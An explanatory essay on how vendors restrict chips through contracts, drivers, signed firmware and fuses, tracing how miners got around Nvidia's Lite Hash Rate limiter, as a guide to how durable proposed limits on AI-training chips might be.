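# How commercial firmware limits on what chips may run were bypassed, and what that shows about their durability

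## What it means for a chip to refuse or slow a workload

A computer chip can often do more than its maker allows. Some graphics cards have run games at full speed but mined cryptocurrency at half speed, and some server processors have shipped with circuits that stayed off until the owner paid for them. The circuits are present and usually work, but a separate mechanism, most often the manufacturer's software, restricts them. Owners have an obvious reason to want these limits removed, and some have removed them.

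Limits on what a chip may run were a commercial matter for decades, and became a public one when researchers proposed similar limits for the chips that train AI systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes firmware (software inside the device) that would block any training job spread across more than 16 graphics processors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests chips that restrict training or inference, the running of a finished model, unless someone authorises it. Nobody knows how long such a limit would last against an owner who wanted to remove it, but there is a record of how long the commercial limits lasted.

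### Why vendors sell the same silicon at two prices

Designing a chip is expensive and making one more copy is cheap, so a vendor would like to serve several markets with one design. But some buyers would pay far more than others. If the vendor offers a cheap version to the poorer buyers, the richer ones will buy it too, unless it is worse in a way they care about. So the vendor makes it worse on purpose, creating what economists call a damaged good.

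An invented example shows why a vendor can profit from selling a restricted card. Suppose a card costs $200 to make, ten gamers would each pay $500 for it, and four firms would each pay $1,500. If the vendor must set a single price, it does best to charge $1,500 and sell only to the firms, for a profit of $5,200. Charging everyone $500 would earn $4,200. Now suppose the vendor can also sell a restricted card that costs the same to make and runs games just as well, but is worth only $700 to the firms. Gamers buy it at $500. The firms will still pay up to $1,300 for the full card, since at that price they come out $200 ahead with either one. The vendor's profit rises to $7,400, the firms pay less than before, and the gamers can now buy a card. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) showed that the practice can leave everyone better off like this.

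This strategy stops working if the restriction lowers the card's value by the same proportion for every buyer. If the cheap card lost half its value for gamers and firms alike, the vendor could charge $250 for it and $1,000 for the full one, and would earn $3,700, less than by selling the full card alone. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the general condition. Let v be what a buyer would pay for the full product, λ(v) what the same buyer would pay for the restricted one, and c the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable when the ratio (λ(v) − c)/(v − c) falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full product alone. The restriction therefore has to reduce the product's value proportionally more for the buyers who value it most. A limit that impairs one lucrative use and leaves other uses unaffected fits this condition very well.

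Intel's 486 processor is an early case. Tredennick (1991) counted three products on essentially the same die, the piece of silicon inside the package. The full 486DX cost $588. The 486SX, with its floating-point unit (the circuit for fractional arithmetic) disabled, cost $258. The 487SX, a full-function part that Intel sold to SX owners as an upgrade, cost $799. A buyer who started with the SX and later added the 487SX paid $1,057 in total for what the DX offered at $588.

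A more innocent explanation for some cheap versions is that they are dies with a fault in one block, sold with that block turned off. In those cases, unlocking the block would give the owner nothing useful. OS/2 Museum doubts that this explains the 486SX, because Intel was shipping the DX in volume from late 1989 and introduced the SX only in mid-1991, after the period when faults would have been most common. The site prefers the account of someone who claimed to have worked on the chip and said that Intel disabled the floating-point unit after production and never tested it. If so, some SX owners would have had a working unit and others a faulty one, with no way to tell which.

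A restriction can be easy to bypass and still help a company charge more for the unrestricted product. McAfee's example is a cheap Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, like the more expensive model. Sharp hid the necessary button under the plastic cover of the remote control, and enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach it. McAfee still thinks the restriction was probably effective, assuming the customers who would pay most for the feature were well-off travellers. Sharp needed most of those travellers to buy the better player, but it could tolerate a few people bypassing the restriction.

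### Where a limit can sit

A vendor can put a limit in a contract, the driver, signed firmware, fuses, or the product's physical parts. The owner has less control at each step in that list.

Nvidia, the dominant maker of graphics processors (GPUs), uses a contract, which nothing in the machine enforces, to keep its GeForce gaming cards out of data centres, where it would rather sell more expensive cards. Fortune (2018) put the price of a high-end GeForce card at upwards of $700 and that of the Tesla V100, a data-centre card, at nearly $10,000. The chips differed, but the gaming card was good enough for many jobs. Since Nvidia sells the card outright, the terms cover only the driver, the software on the host computer that lets programs use the card. Earlier terms barred customers from deploying the driver in a data centre, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia's *Terms and Conditions* (2024)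 keep the ban but drop the exception.

The vendor can rewrite such terms at any time, and the customer can ignore them. A breach ends the agreement and obliges the customer to destroy every copy of the driver, but Nvidia has to find out about it first. Nvidia also has to decide what counts as a data centre, because the earlier contract doesn't define the term. A spokesperson said at the time that most academic projects were too small to qualify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers have bought gaming cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI anyway.

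A limit in the driver is stronger, because the driver can slow a program down. But the driver runs on the owner's computer, so the owner can run an old version or try someone else's driver, such as Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia cards that began outside the company. Vendors resist by keeping their code closed and forbidding customers to modify it. Altering a closed driver takes skill, but once one person has done it, others can copy the altered file.

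Firmware runs on the device, below the driver. Putting a limit in firmware instead of the driver helps only a little if the owner can overwrite the firmware. It helps more if the firmware is signed, because the chip then accepts only firmware with a valid cryptographic signature from the vendor. Producing that signature takes a private key that the vendor keeps to itself.

Nvidia's GPUs contain small auxiliary processors, called Falcons, that handle start-up, power management and security. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how they check firmware on Ampere-generation chips. The driver has the most privileged firmware copied into a Falcon, where a small program in read-only memory built into the chip verifies its signature. That firmware then verifies and starts the next, less privileged piece. The driver can deliver the files and trigger the process,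 but it cannot perform some privileged steps.

This shift of control was deliberate. In September 2014, an Nvidia engineer told Nouveau's developers that from the Maxwell generation on, certain functions would be open only to firmware Nvidia had signed (Ritger, 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). The set of functions was small, but Ritger expected it to grow slowly and suspected that this would "not be the most popular decision".

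To change a limit in signed firmware, an outsider needs the vendor's private key, a flaw in the checking process, or a flaw in firmware that the vendor has already signed. The signature on a flawed version stays valid after the vendor fixes the bug, so old flaws can remain usable. To prevent this, rollback protection stores on the chip the lowest firmware version it will accept. That number can only go up, and the chip rejects anything older. But the owner often decides when to update, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) points out that if the owner never installs the corrected version, the number never rises and the chip can run the flawed version indefinitely.

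Fuses are more final because their bits can change from 0 to 1 but never back (NXP, *Fuse Usage on i.MX Devices*). In the simplest kind, a current melts a strip of material and breaks a circuit. AMD's patent *Method and apparatus to control access to device enable features* (Miranda, House and Bachand, 2013) explains that manufacturers use fuses to set properties such as voltage, clock frequency and cache settings at the end of production, and that these settings often determine which market a processor goes to.

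After that even the vendor cannot restore a blown fuse, though it can design a way around one. The AMD patent describes a second set of fuses that can override the first, with access protected by a random number that is different for every chip. Partly for economic reasons, the patent suggests making the number long enough that breaking the lock would cost more than the altered chip would gain in value. In its worked example, an attacker who tries one number per millisecond should need 18 months on average, or about 47 billion attempts. A 37-bit number is long enough for this.

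However, a fuse only stores a setting. A circuit or program has to read that setting and act on it, and if firmware does this, a flaw in the firmware can make the fuse ineffective.

Finally, a vendor can leave a part out. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* describes its CMP cards, which were built for cryptocurrency mining and lack display outputs. Software can't add the missing outputs, so the owner would have to rebuild the board, which takes parts and labour for every card. This makes the limit strong, but the vendor has to make a separate product and can't sell the missing part later as a software upgrade.

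Products often combine layers. When Nvidia announced a mining limit on one of its gaming cards in 2021, it told the press that a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the chip and the firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. The design determines whether such a combination is as strong as its strongest layer or only as strong as its weakest. If the driver alone can turn off the limit, the signature on the firmware does not help.

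### Workload restrictions, feature locks and licences

A workload restriction limits a program according to what it does. A feature lock disables or slows a function of the chip for every program. A licence is a digital permission that the device or its driver checks before enabling a function, though vendors also use the word for their contracts. Three cases help to distinguish these terms.

The GeForce RTX 3060 of February 2021 was the card behind that "secure handshake". Nvidia designed its driver to detect "specific attributes" of the algorithm for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and to cut the hash rate, or mining speed, by around 50 percent. Games were meant to run as before. This workload restriction became known as Lite Hash Rate, or LHR. Because it depends on recognizing mining, it can miss a mining program or slow a program that has nothing to do with mining.

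The second case is Intel's On Demand scheme, under which owners of certain Xeon server processors could pay to activate extra circuits, including accelerators for moving data and balancing load. According to Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand*, basic functions worked from installation and the others stayed inactive until the customer activated them. An inactive accelerator was inactive for every workload, so this was a feature lock. Customers could unlock it by buying a licence once, and Intel also offered metered use. The scheme seems to be over. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website.

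A feature lock can look like a workload restriction from outside. The 486SX was slow only in programs that did a lot of floating-point arithmetic, but the chip did not detect those programs. They ran slowly because the circuit for that arithmetic was turned off.

As Intel's scheme shows, a licence lifts a limit, which can apply to one accelerator or to the whole chip. Petrie's proposal for AI chips would limit the whole chip. Each licence would be a small signed file containing the identity of one chip, a number that prevents reuse, and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip would stop when the allowance ran out. Petrie expects this to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining restrictions because the chip would not need to distinguish one kind of work from another.

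The third case is Nvidia's ban on using GeForce drivers in data centres. Its purpose resembles that of a workload restriction, since it concerns what customers do with the card, but technically it is none of the three. The clause does not slow the card in a data centre, and no device checks a permission. O'Gara and colleagues similarly distinguish the digital licence that a chip reads from legal permissions such as export licences. A contract can still support a technical limit. Nvidia's 2024 terms forbid customers to bypass any technical limitation in the software, so a customer who defeats a lock in the driver also breaks the agreement.

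### Full, partial and reusable bypasses

A full bypass restores everything the restriction took away, while a partial bypass recovers some of the lost performance and leaves the restriction active. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) reports that programmers can recover part of the arithmetic speed of the CMP 170HX, one of Nvidia's mining cards, by changing their own code. Even a partial bypass can be valuable to owners because they care about price. If a restricted card costs half as much as an unrestricted one and a partial bypass brings it to 70 percent of the unrestricted card's speed, it does 40 percent more work per dollar of purchase price.

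It also matters whether a bypass can be reused, because a reusable one works on every unit of a model with almost no further effort. Nvidia itself supplied a clear example when it published a developer driver that removed the RTX 3060's mining limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the file, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* found numerous copies already online.

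The lock in AMD's patent is at the other extreme. Each processor has a different number, so someone who spends 18 months guessing one number has opened only one processor. Many physical methods fall in between, because anyone can learn a published technique but someone still has to apply it to each unit by hand. Petrie therefore thinks it most important to stop attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, and worries less about those that need delicate hardware work or expensive equipment. If each card takes an hour of soldering, a hobbyist with two cards can finish in an evening, but a company with ten thousand needs about five years of full-time work from one technician, and would also lose the cards that the technician ruins.

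## How Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter recognised mining

To slow mining without slowing games, the RTX 3060's limiter had to distinguish mining from other programs. Nvidia never published how the limiter did this, but the mining algorithm is public, and one can work out from it what a limiter could detect and what a miner could change.

### How Ethash works

Ethereum's miners competed to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger, and whoever added a block earned new coins. To add one, a miner had to find a number, called a nonce, that gave a small enough result when hashed together with a summary of the block. Hashing scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can predict the result, so miners tried one nonce after another. The hash rate is the number of attempts per second, and a good graphics card makes tens of millions.

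In Ethereum's hash function, Ethash, every attempt depends on a very large table of scrambled data. Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash* gives the steps:

1. The miner hashes the block summary and the nonce to get 64 bytes, and writes them out twice to fill a 128-byte "mix".
2. The miner uses the mix to calculate a position in the table, and reads the 128 bytes stored there.
3. The miner blends those bytes into the mix with some simple arithmetic. The new mix determines the next position.
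4. After 64 reads, the miner compresses the mix, hashes it once more and compares the result with the target.

Each read depends on the one before, so a miner can't fetch all 64 pieces at once, but it can work on many nonces in parallel. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, which documents a miner for a different type of chip, describes making the first read for a whole batch of nonces, then the second read for the whole batch, and so on, which keeps the memory busy.

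The table started at 1 GiB and grew by 8 MiB every 30,000 blocks. It had grown to about 4.1 GiB by March 2021, when Ethereum reached 12 million blocks. The fast cache on a graphics chip holds only a few megabytes, so nearly every read goes to the card's separate memory chips. Mining speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the card can fetch from those chips.

One attempt needs 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. GPU-Monkey's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 in Crypto-Mining Ethereum Hashrate (MH/s)* gives the card's bandwidth as 360 GB/s, which is enough for about 44 million attempts per second. That is close to the 42 MH/s that the mining pool 2Miners measured on the RTX 3060 in the first seconds, before the limiter took effect.

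Calculating table entries as needed would increase a miner's memory traffic. Each 64-byte entry takes 256 reads from a much smaller table, and an attempt uses 128 entries, so the miner would have to read about 2 MiB per attempt instead of 8 KiB, or 256 times as much. Anyone who checks a winning nonce calculates entries this way, which is practical for a single attempt but not for the many that mining requires.

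Ethereum's developers chose this design to keep specialised chips from dominating mining. *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, estimates that a custom chip could be about 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary hardware at Bitcoin's algorithm, but only about twice as efficient at Ethash, because it needs the same memory as ordinary hardware. Graphics cards therefore stayed competitive, and miners bought them in huge numbers.

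The same design makes Ethash stand out. A game runs many different small programs to draw each frame, works mostly with fractional numbers, and often reads data close to what it has just read. Ethash repeats one short program for hours, uses only whole numbers, and saturates the memory with reads scattered across several gigabytes while doing little arithmetic on the results. Graphics chips contain counters that record how busy their parts are, so a limiter could in principle detect this combination without reading the program's code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060 Ti "LHR" Cards*, judged the workload "rather easy to tell apart" from games and even from other computing.

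### What Nvidia said and what outsiders guessed

Nvidia gave no detail about how the limiter detected mining beyond the phrase "specific attributes". ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that the limiter would act only on Ethash-like algorithms and on Dagger Hashimoto, the research design that preceded Ethash. A spokesperson told ITPro that Nvidia had targeted Ethereum's coin because people considered it the most profitable to mine on a graphics card.

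Nvidia narrowed its claim about how well the limiter was protected. It first told PC Gamer that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". Its updated statement, which introduced the "secure handshake", said that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver. That covers an owner who edits the driver, but not a miner who changes the mining program so that the limiter never acts, nor a mistake by Nvidia.

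Some experts thought the protection was close to complete. Kristy-Leigh Minehan, who had worked for two mining companies, argued in The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) that a bypass would have to be an inside job, because it would require Nvidia's private key to sign a custom driver and firmware. Later that month, Nvidia itself accidentally published a developer driver that lifted the limit, so a bypass did not require stealing the key.

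Everything else about the mechanism is inference, and the inferences conflict. A Reverse Engineering Stack Exchange user, in an answer they call mostly speculative, guesses that the limiter detects the repeated hashing, either by analysing the program's code or by observing it as it runs. A commenter objects that the limiter acts on memory accesses. Both are plausible, since Ethash hashes at the beginning and end of each attempt and reads memory in between.

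On the first RTX 3060s, 2Miners found that the hash rate fell from 42 MH/s to between 24 and 26 MH/s after a few seconds. The delay is weak evidence that the limiter measured what the program was doing, since a driver that recognised the mining program from its code before starting it could have applied the limit at once. However, a slow or poorly implemented check of the code could cause the same delay.

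The limiter may also have checked for signs of a mining rig that were unrelated to the algorithm. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, inferred from the accidental driver and from miners' experiments that these signs included a card having no monitor attached or a very narrow connection to the computer. Miners often put many cards on one cheap motherboard, with a single data lane for each, because Ethash exchanges little data with the rest of the machine. Both signs depend on how the card is installed, so an owner can change them without altering the mining program.

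### The Octopus episode

On 10 March 2021, two weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, an anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot of eight of the cards, each running at just over 45 MH/s, the speed an RTX 3060 should reach on Ethereum with no limiter. The post credited a Chinese modification. Headlines followed, including TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. TechRadar mentioned a Vietnamese Facebook group that had supposedly confirmed the modification.

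The cards were mining Conflux, not Ethereum, with an algorithm called Octopus, and nothing had been modified. The account posted a correction within hours, and a second image showing about 25 MH/s on Ethereum. None of the Chinese miners and pool operators The Block asked had seen a working bypass. According to HotHardware's *No, NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 Crypto Mining Hash Rate Limiter Hasn't Been Hacked*, some readers had been suspicious from the start because the first image was cropped.

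The hash rate misled people because Octopus is a close relative of Ethash. *Conflux Protocol Specification* (Li and Yang, 2021) describes an algorithm that builds its table in the same way as Ethash but makes 32 reads of 256 bytes per attempt, where Ethash makes 64 reads of 128, so both read 8,192 bytes. A card with enough computing power to keep up will therefore run both at the same speed, and its hash rate alone can't show which coin it is mining.

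The limiter can't have slowed every program that filled the memory bandwidth with scattered reads from a huge table, because Octopus does that and wasn't slowed. Nvidia must have used a more specific test or deliberately exempted other coins. The test may have measured the amount of arithmetic. Before its reads, Octopus evaluates a polynomial with 1,024 coefficients at 32 points, which takes about 32,000 multiplications per attempt if done in the obvious way. Ethash's 64 blending steps take about 2,000. A limiter triggered by busy memory and idle arithmetic units could well have missed Octopus. The test could also have used the size of each read or the program's code.

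A YouTuber called CryptoLeo had tested the card on several other coins before its launch, so none of this should have been news in March. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that the card still earned about $6.50 a day on Octopus or on Cortex, another coin's algorithm. At the list price of $329, it would have paid for itself in about 50 days.

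This hole in the limiter was smaller than it looks, because a coin's network pays out a roughly fixed amount per day, which its miners share. If a large part of Ethereum's miners had moved to Conflux, each would have earned far less than $6.50. Nvidia could therefore ignore such coins as long as they stayed small.

### Programs that resemble mining

The opposite mistake is to slow a customer who isn't mining. Tom's Hardware said a limiter that tried to detect mining in general might also slow machine learning, cryptography and graphics work. Some of this work does resemble Ethash. A machine-learning recommendation system, for example, may look up short rows scattered across tables of many gigabytes and do little arithmetic on each. Some database searches behave similarly.

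Even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms if few of the card's users mine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limiter catches 99 percent of mining sessions and wrongly slows 0.1 percent of all other sessions. If one session in a thousand is mining, then out of a million sessions the limiter slows 990 that are mining and 999 that are not, so about half of the sessions it slows are ones Nvidia did not want to discourage.

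LHR seems to have avoided this problem in practice. By May 2021 Smith had not seen the limit take effect in any other use of the RTX 3060. This is weak evidence about unusual scientific or database programs, which reviewers of gaming cards seldom run, but slowing popular software would have caused a public outcry.

Nvidia's incentives suggest a narrow target for the limiter. Missing a minor coin would send a few more cards to miners, but slowing a customer's ordinary work would mean the product didn't perform as advertised. However, the narrower the target, the less a miner has to change to fall outside it.

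### Miners who change the pattern

Miners have no control over much of Ethash, because other computers on the network check each winning nonce by repeating the calculation. A miner who skips a read, or reads from somewhere else, gets a wrong answer and earns nothing. Each attempt therefore has to use the same 64 pieces of the table that a check would use.

The miner does control how the code is written, how many nonces the card works on together, how fast it runs, and what else it does at the same time. A limiter that recognises particular code is therefore fragile, because the same calculation can be written in many ways. One that measures memory traffic is harder to evade, but it needs a threshold, and a miner can try to stay just under it.

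Disguising mining as another workload slows it down, but the stricter the limit, the more slowdown a miner will accept. The limiter cuts an RTX 3060 from about 44 million attempts per second (MH/s) to about 22, so any disguise that takes away less than half of the card's full speed is worth using. If a disguise used up 30 percent of the memory bandwidth, the miner would still get about 31 MH/s, 40 percent more than the limiter allowed. Miners eventually recovered part of the lost speed and later, on most cards, all of it.

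A coin's developers can also change the algorithm. *EIP-1057* proposed replacing Ethash with ProgPoW, a variant that inserts a random sequence of arithmetic and changes it every 2 to 12 minutes. The proposal was meant to keep out specialised chips, and Ethereum never adopted it. If it had, a limiter that recognised fixed code would have been out of date within minutes. A limiter based on memory traffic might have kept working, since ProgPoW still makes 64 large reads per attempt, but it would have had to handle bigger reads and much more arithmetic.

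### The later versions

Nvidia first revised the limiter because it had accidentally released the developer driver. Owners of existing RTX 3060s could keep using that driver, so Nvidia had to make new cards incompatible with it. On 29 April 2021, Nvidia released driver 466.27. Its *Metro Exodus Enhanced Edition Game Ready Driver* states that this driver updates the limiter and that products shipped from mid-May require it.

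Version numbers alone could not have enforced this. The accidental driver was number 470.05, which is higher than 466.27 even though Nvidia released it earlier, so a card that only rejected lower numbers would have accepted it. AleksandarK, in *NVIDIA to Introduce a New GeForce RTX 3060 GPU SKU*, passed on a report that a chip labelled GA106-302 would replace the original GA106-300, and HEXUS reported that the new cards would also have a new device ID, the number by which a card identifies itself to the computer. The new ID would help with enforcement because a driver written before the new cards existed would not have it on its list.

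Smith suspected that Nvidia had blown a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware. The newer firmware would then require a recent driver, which would enforce the limit or at least help to. Smith called this an educated guess and compared it to the way game consoles are protected. If the guess is right, the revision added the rollback protection that the launch version lacked.

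TechPowerUp reported that in a test by the Chinese site Expreview, the revised card mined at about 21 MH/s from the start, without the original's few seconds at full speed. Nvidia sold it under the same name with no new label, since the RTX 3060 had always had a limiter.

In May Nvidia extended the limiter to more powerful cards. Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would mine Ethereum at a reduced rate and carry the LHR label on the box and in shop listings. According to Smith, these cards needed driver 466.71 or later.

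The most expensive card, the RTX 3090, stayed unrestricted. According to Smith, this was because it was a poorer investment for miners anyway, and the hash rates per dollar support this. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists it at 121 MH/s, which at $1,500 is about 81 MH/s per thousand dollars. An RTX 3060 at list price offered about 134 without the limiter and 67 with it.

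A third version appeared on the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB model of the RTX 3080, both released in January 2022. Little is public about what changed. Spiria's *Partial checkmate to Nvidia's cryptomining checks* mentions it only when reporting a statement by the mining company NiceHash that its bypass for the other LHR cards would not speed up these two.

### Why Nvidia left existing cards alone

Nvidia had sold RTX 3080s, 3070s and 3060 Tis for months before it restricted those models, and it did not slow the cards people already owned. It could have tried to, because the driver that limited the RTX 3060 also ran on these cards. PC Gamer's staff at first assumed that the driver would slow them too, but Nvidia told them otherwise, according to their article *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

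The outlet thought this was fair because some people had bought their cards for mining, and suggested that slowing those cards after sale might have led to legal trouble. Smith similarly suspected that Nvidia needed the LHR label for legal reasons, since the new cards did less than earlier ones of the same name. Nvidia said it used the label so that customers would know what they were buying.

It would also have been hard to limit the older cards through a new driver, because their firmware accepted older drivers that contained no limit for them. A miner who heard that the next driver would halve the card's earnings could choose not to install it. Gamers, who need new drivers for new games, would have updated. Smith expected the remaining unrestricted cards to sell out quickly, and thought the limiter would face its real test after that, when miners ran short of cards.

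## How miners defeated the limiter and what it achieved

### Nvidia's own driver

The first bypass took miners no effort, because it came from a driver that Nvidia released by accident. In mid-March 2021, about three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the Japanese site PC Watch reported that the card mined Ethereum at full speed with this development driver, version 470.05, which Nvidia had released through a channel for developers and Windows testers. According to Mui's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptomining Limiter Can Be Bypassed*, two German sites then confirmed this. One of them, HardwareLuxx, got just over 35 MH/s with modified firmware on the card, and over 41 MH/s, close to the card's unrestricted speed, after restoring the original firmware.

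AnandTech had warned in February that miners would need to break only one driver to unlock every RTX 3060. They did not have to break any, because Nvidia itself released a driver that did not enforce the limit. Nvidia explained that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The "secure handshake" did not prevent this, because such a check can establish only that a driver is genuine, and this one was. Nvidia had assumed that every driver it released would enforce the limit.

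The revised chips of May 2021 shut this driver out, though owners of the first RTX 3060s could keep using it.

### Staying partly under the limit

Owners of the newer cards had to wait until 15 August 2021, when the developers of NBMiner, a mining program, released a version that they said restored up to 70 percent of full speed. Liu reported in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* that the developers recommended 68 percent as the most stable level, and that the program ran on Nvidia's latest drivers. Liu estimated that an RTX 3060 Ti, which the limiter had cut from about 60 MH/s to 30, could now reach 41.

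The best continuous record comes from 2Miners, which tested successive versions on the RTX 3080 Ti, one of Nvidia's most powerful gaming cards. 2Miners is a pool that combines many miners' work and shares out the rewards, so it benefits when more people mine, and its test reports end by inviting readers to join. It put the card's unrestricted speed at 116 MH/s and its restricted speed at 64 MH/s. NBMiner's August version ran at 77 to 78 MH/s, or 67 percent of full speed, slightly less than the developers had promised. A version released on 24 November ran at 83 to 85 MH/s, or 72 percent. A rival program, T-Rex, had already reached about 85 MH/s in October.

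These figures suggest that the limiter acted only when mining rose above a certain rate, and that it then cut the card's rate well below that threshold. A program that mined steadily at 78 MH/s could therefore avoid the penalty that held ordinary mining software to 64 MH/s. Nvidia had apparently assumed that miners would run their cards at full speed and trigger the limiter. When 2Miners later used T-Rex to mine a second coin alongside Ethereum, the program lowered its Ethereum rate over the first two hours, which is consistent with finding the trigger point by trial and error.

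The bypass was partial and restored a modest share of the 52 MH/s that the limiter had taken from the card, about a quarter with the August version and nearly 40 percent with the November version. But miners compare their income with what they would earn without the bypass, and by that measure they gained 21 percent in August and 31 percent by November with the same card.

### Mining two coins at once

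Even with these programs, a limited card had spare capacity. The T-Rex version of 7 October 2021 used it to mine a second coin, which the limiter didn't slow, while mining Ethereum at a low rate. HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter* describes the split as roughly 30 percent Ethereum and 70 percent the other coin. Miners would have preferred the reverse, but TechSpot's *New software circumvents Nvidia's LHR limiter by dual mining* notes that Ethereum's share could not go above 30 percent.

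2Miners tried mining Ethereum and Ravencoin together on the RTX 3080 Ti. The card ran at about 55 MH/s when mining Ravencoin alone and about 35 MH/s on each coin when mining both. Those speeds were 30 percent of its full speed on Ethereum and 65 percent of its full speed on Ravencoin, so the card was doing about 95 percent of the work it was capable of. With Ergo instead of Ravencoin, the two shares added up to about 100 percent, but 2Miners could not get the cards to run stably at that level.

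Nvidia aimed the limiter at Ethereum on the assumption that other coins paid too little to matter. That assumption was reasonably sound while miners had to choose between Ethereum and another coin, but less so once a card could mine a second coin and still earn most of the Ethereum income the limiter allowed.

Whether mining two coins at once paid more depended on the second coin. T-Rex could already mine Ethereum alone at 73 percent of full speed. Adding Ravencoin cut that by 43 percentage points, to 30 percent, but let the card also mine Ravencoin at 65 percent of full speed. The combination earned more only if mining Ravencoin alone at full speed would have earned at least two thirds as much as mining Ethereum alone at full speed. 2Miners used a profit calculator and found that mining both could pay better under certain conditions. As with Conflux, the gain would have shrunk as more miners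 did the same.

### A theft and a fake

In February 2022 a program appeared that supposedly unlocked LHR cards completely, but it contained malware. Sims, in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*, places this about a week before the attackers' threat.

Late that month a hacker group called Lapsus$ claimed to have broken into Nvidia's network and taken more than a terabyte of data, including schematics and driver and firmware source code. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022), the group at first demanded that Nvidia remove LHR from its RTX 30 cards, rather than asking for money. It then also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source forever, and threatened to publish its folder of hardware files. PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's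 hash rate limiter* reports that the group boasted the folder included "everything about falcon", the small processors that check the card's firmware.

Lapsus$ also offered a bypass for sale for $1 million, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers try to cash in on crypto mining tool for Nvidia GPUs* and TechRadar's *Hackers demanding million-dollar prize for leaked Nvidia GPU mining bypass*. The tool supposedly defeated the second version of the limiter, found on mid-2021 cards, without replacing any firmware. PC Gamer found no confirmation of this. The security company Sophos pointed out that nobody would buy the tool if Nvidia gave in to the group's demand and removed the limiter for everyone.

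Digital Trends thought the price made no sense, because coin prices were falling and Ethereum was about to abandon mining. That is obviously right for a single miner but less clear for a large company. In January 2022 an unrestricted RTX 3090, which mines at 121 MH/s, earned just under $4 a day. At that rate, raising an RTX 3080 Ti from 84 to 116 MH/s was worth about $1 a day, or around $200 between the start of March and the end of Ethereum mining in September. A company with 5,000 such cards would have roughly broken even if the thieves had delivered, the tool had worked, and coin prices had held up (they didn't). No buyer is known.

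### The full unlocks of May 2022

On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that fully removed the limit on most LHR cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). The next day, NBMiner's developers released a version that they said did the same. Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reported that another company, Kryptex, soon followed.

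The claims held up in testing. In *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, Tom's Hardware raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110, stopping there because the card's memory chips had reached 108 °C. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the Polish site Benchmark.pl reached 117 MH/s, up from between 85 and 88, but that a few RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement. 2Miners measured 115 to 118 MH/s with the new NBMiner.

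The 2Miners result is more reliable than one might expect from a company with something to gain, because it is backed by a count of shares as well as the speed that the mining program displays. Shares are near-miss results that miners send to their pool to prove how much hashing they have done. On three Windows machines with two cards each, 2Miners counted 7,360 shares in about 77 hours. Each share represents 8,726 million hashes on average, which works out at 116 MH/s per card, with a statistical error of about 1 percent. 2Miners had given the same figure for a card with no limiter.

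The assumption that failed this time is harder to identify because NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably, as Mann suggests, to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. Ordinary mining software, running on the owner's computer with Nvidia's own drivers, could now get the card to mine at full speed. Minehan had expected a bypass to require Nvidia's private key, but the unlocks came as programs that people downloaded and ran, and the reviewers who tested them describe no change to the card's firmware. So the signature probably did prevent changes to the firmware, but that was not enough to keep the limit in place.

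Nvidia could have tried to fix the flaw in a later driver, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that miners would stay on the flawed one.

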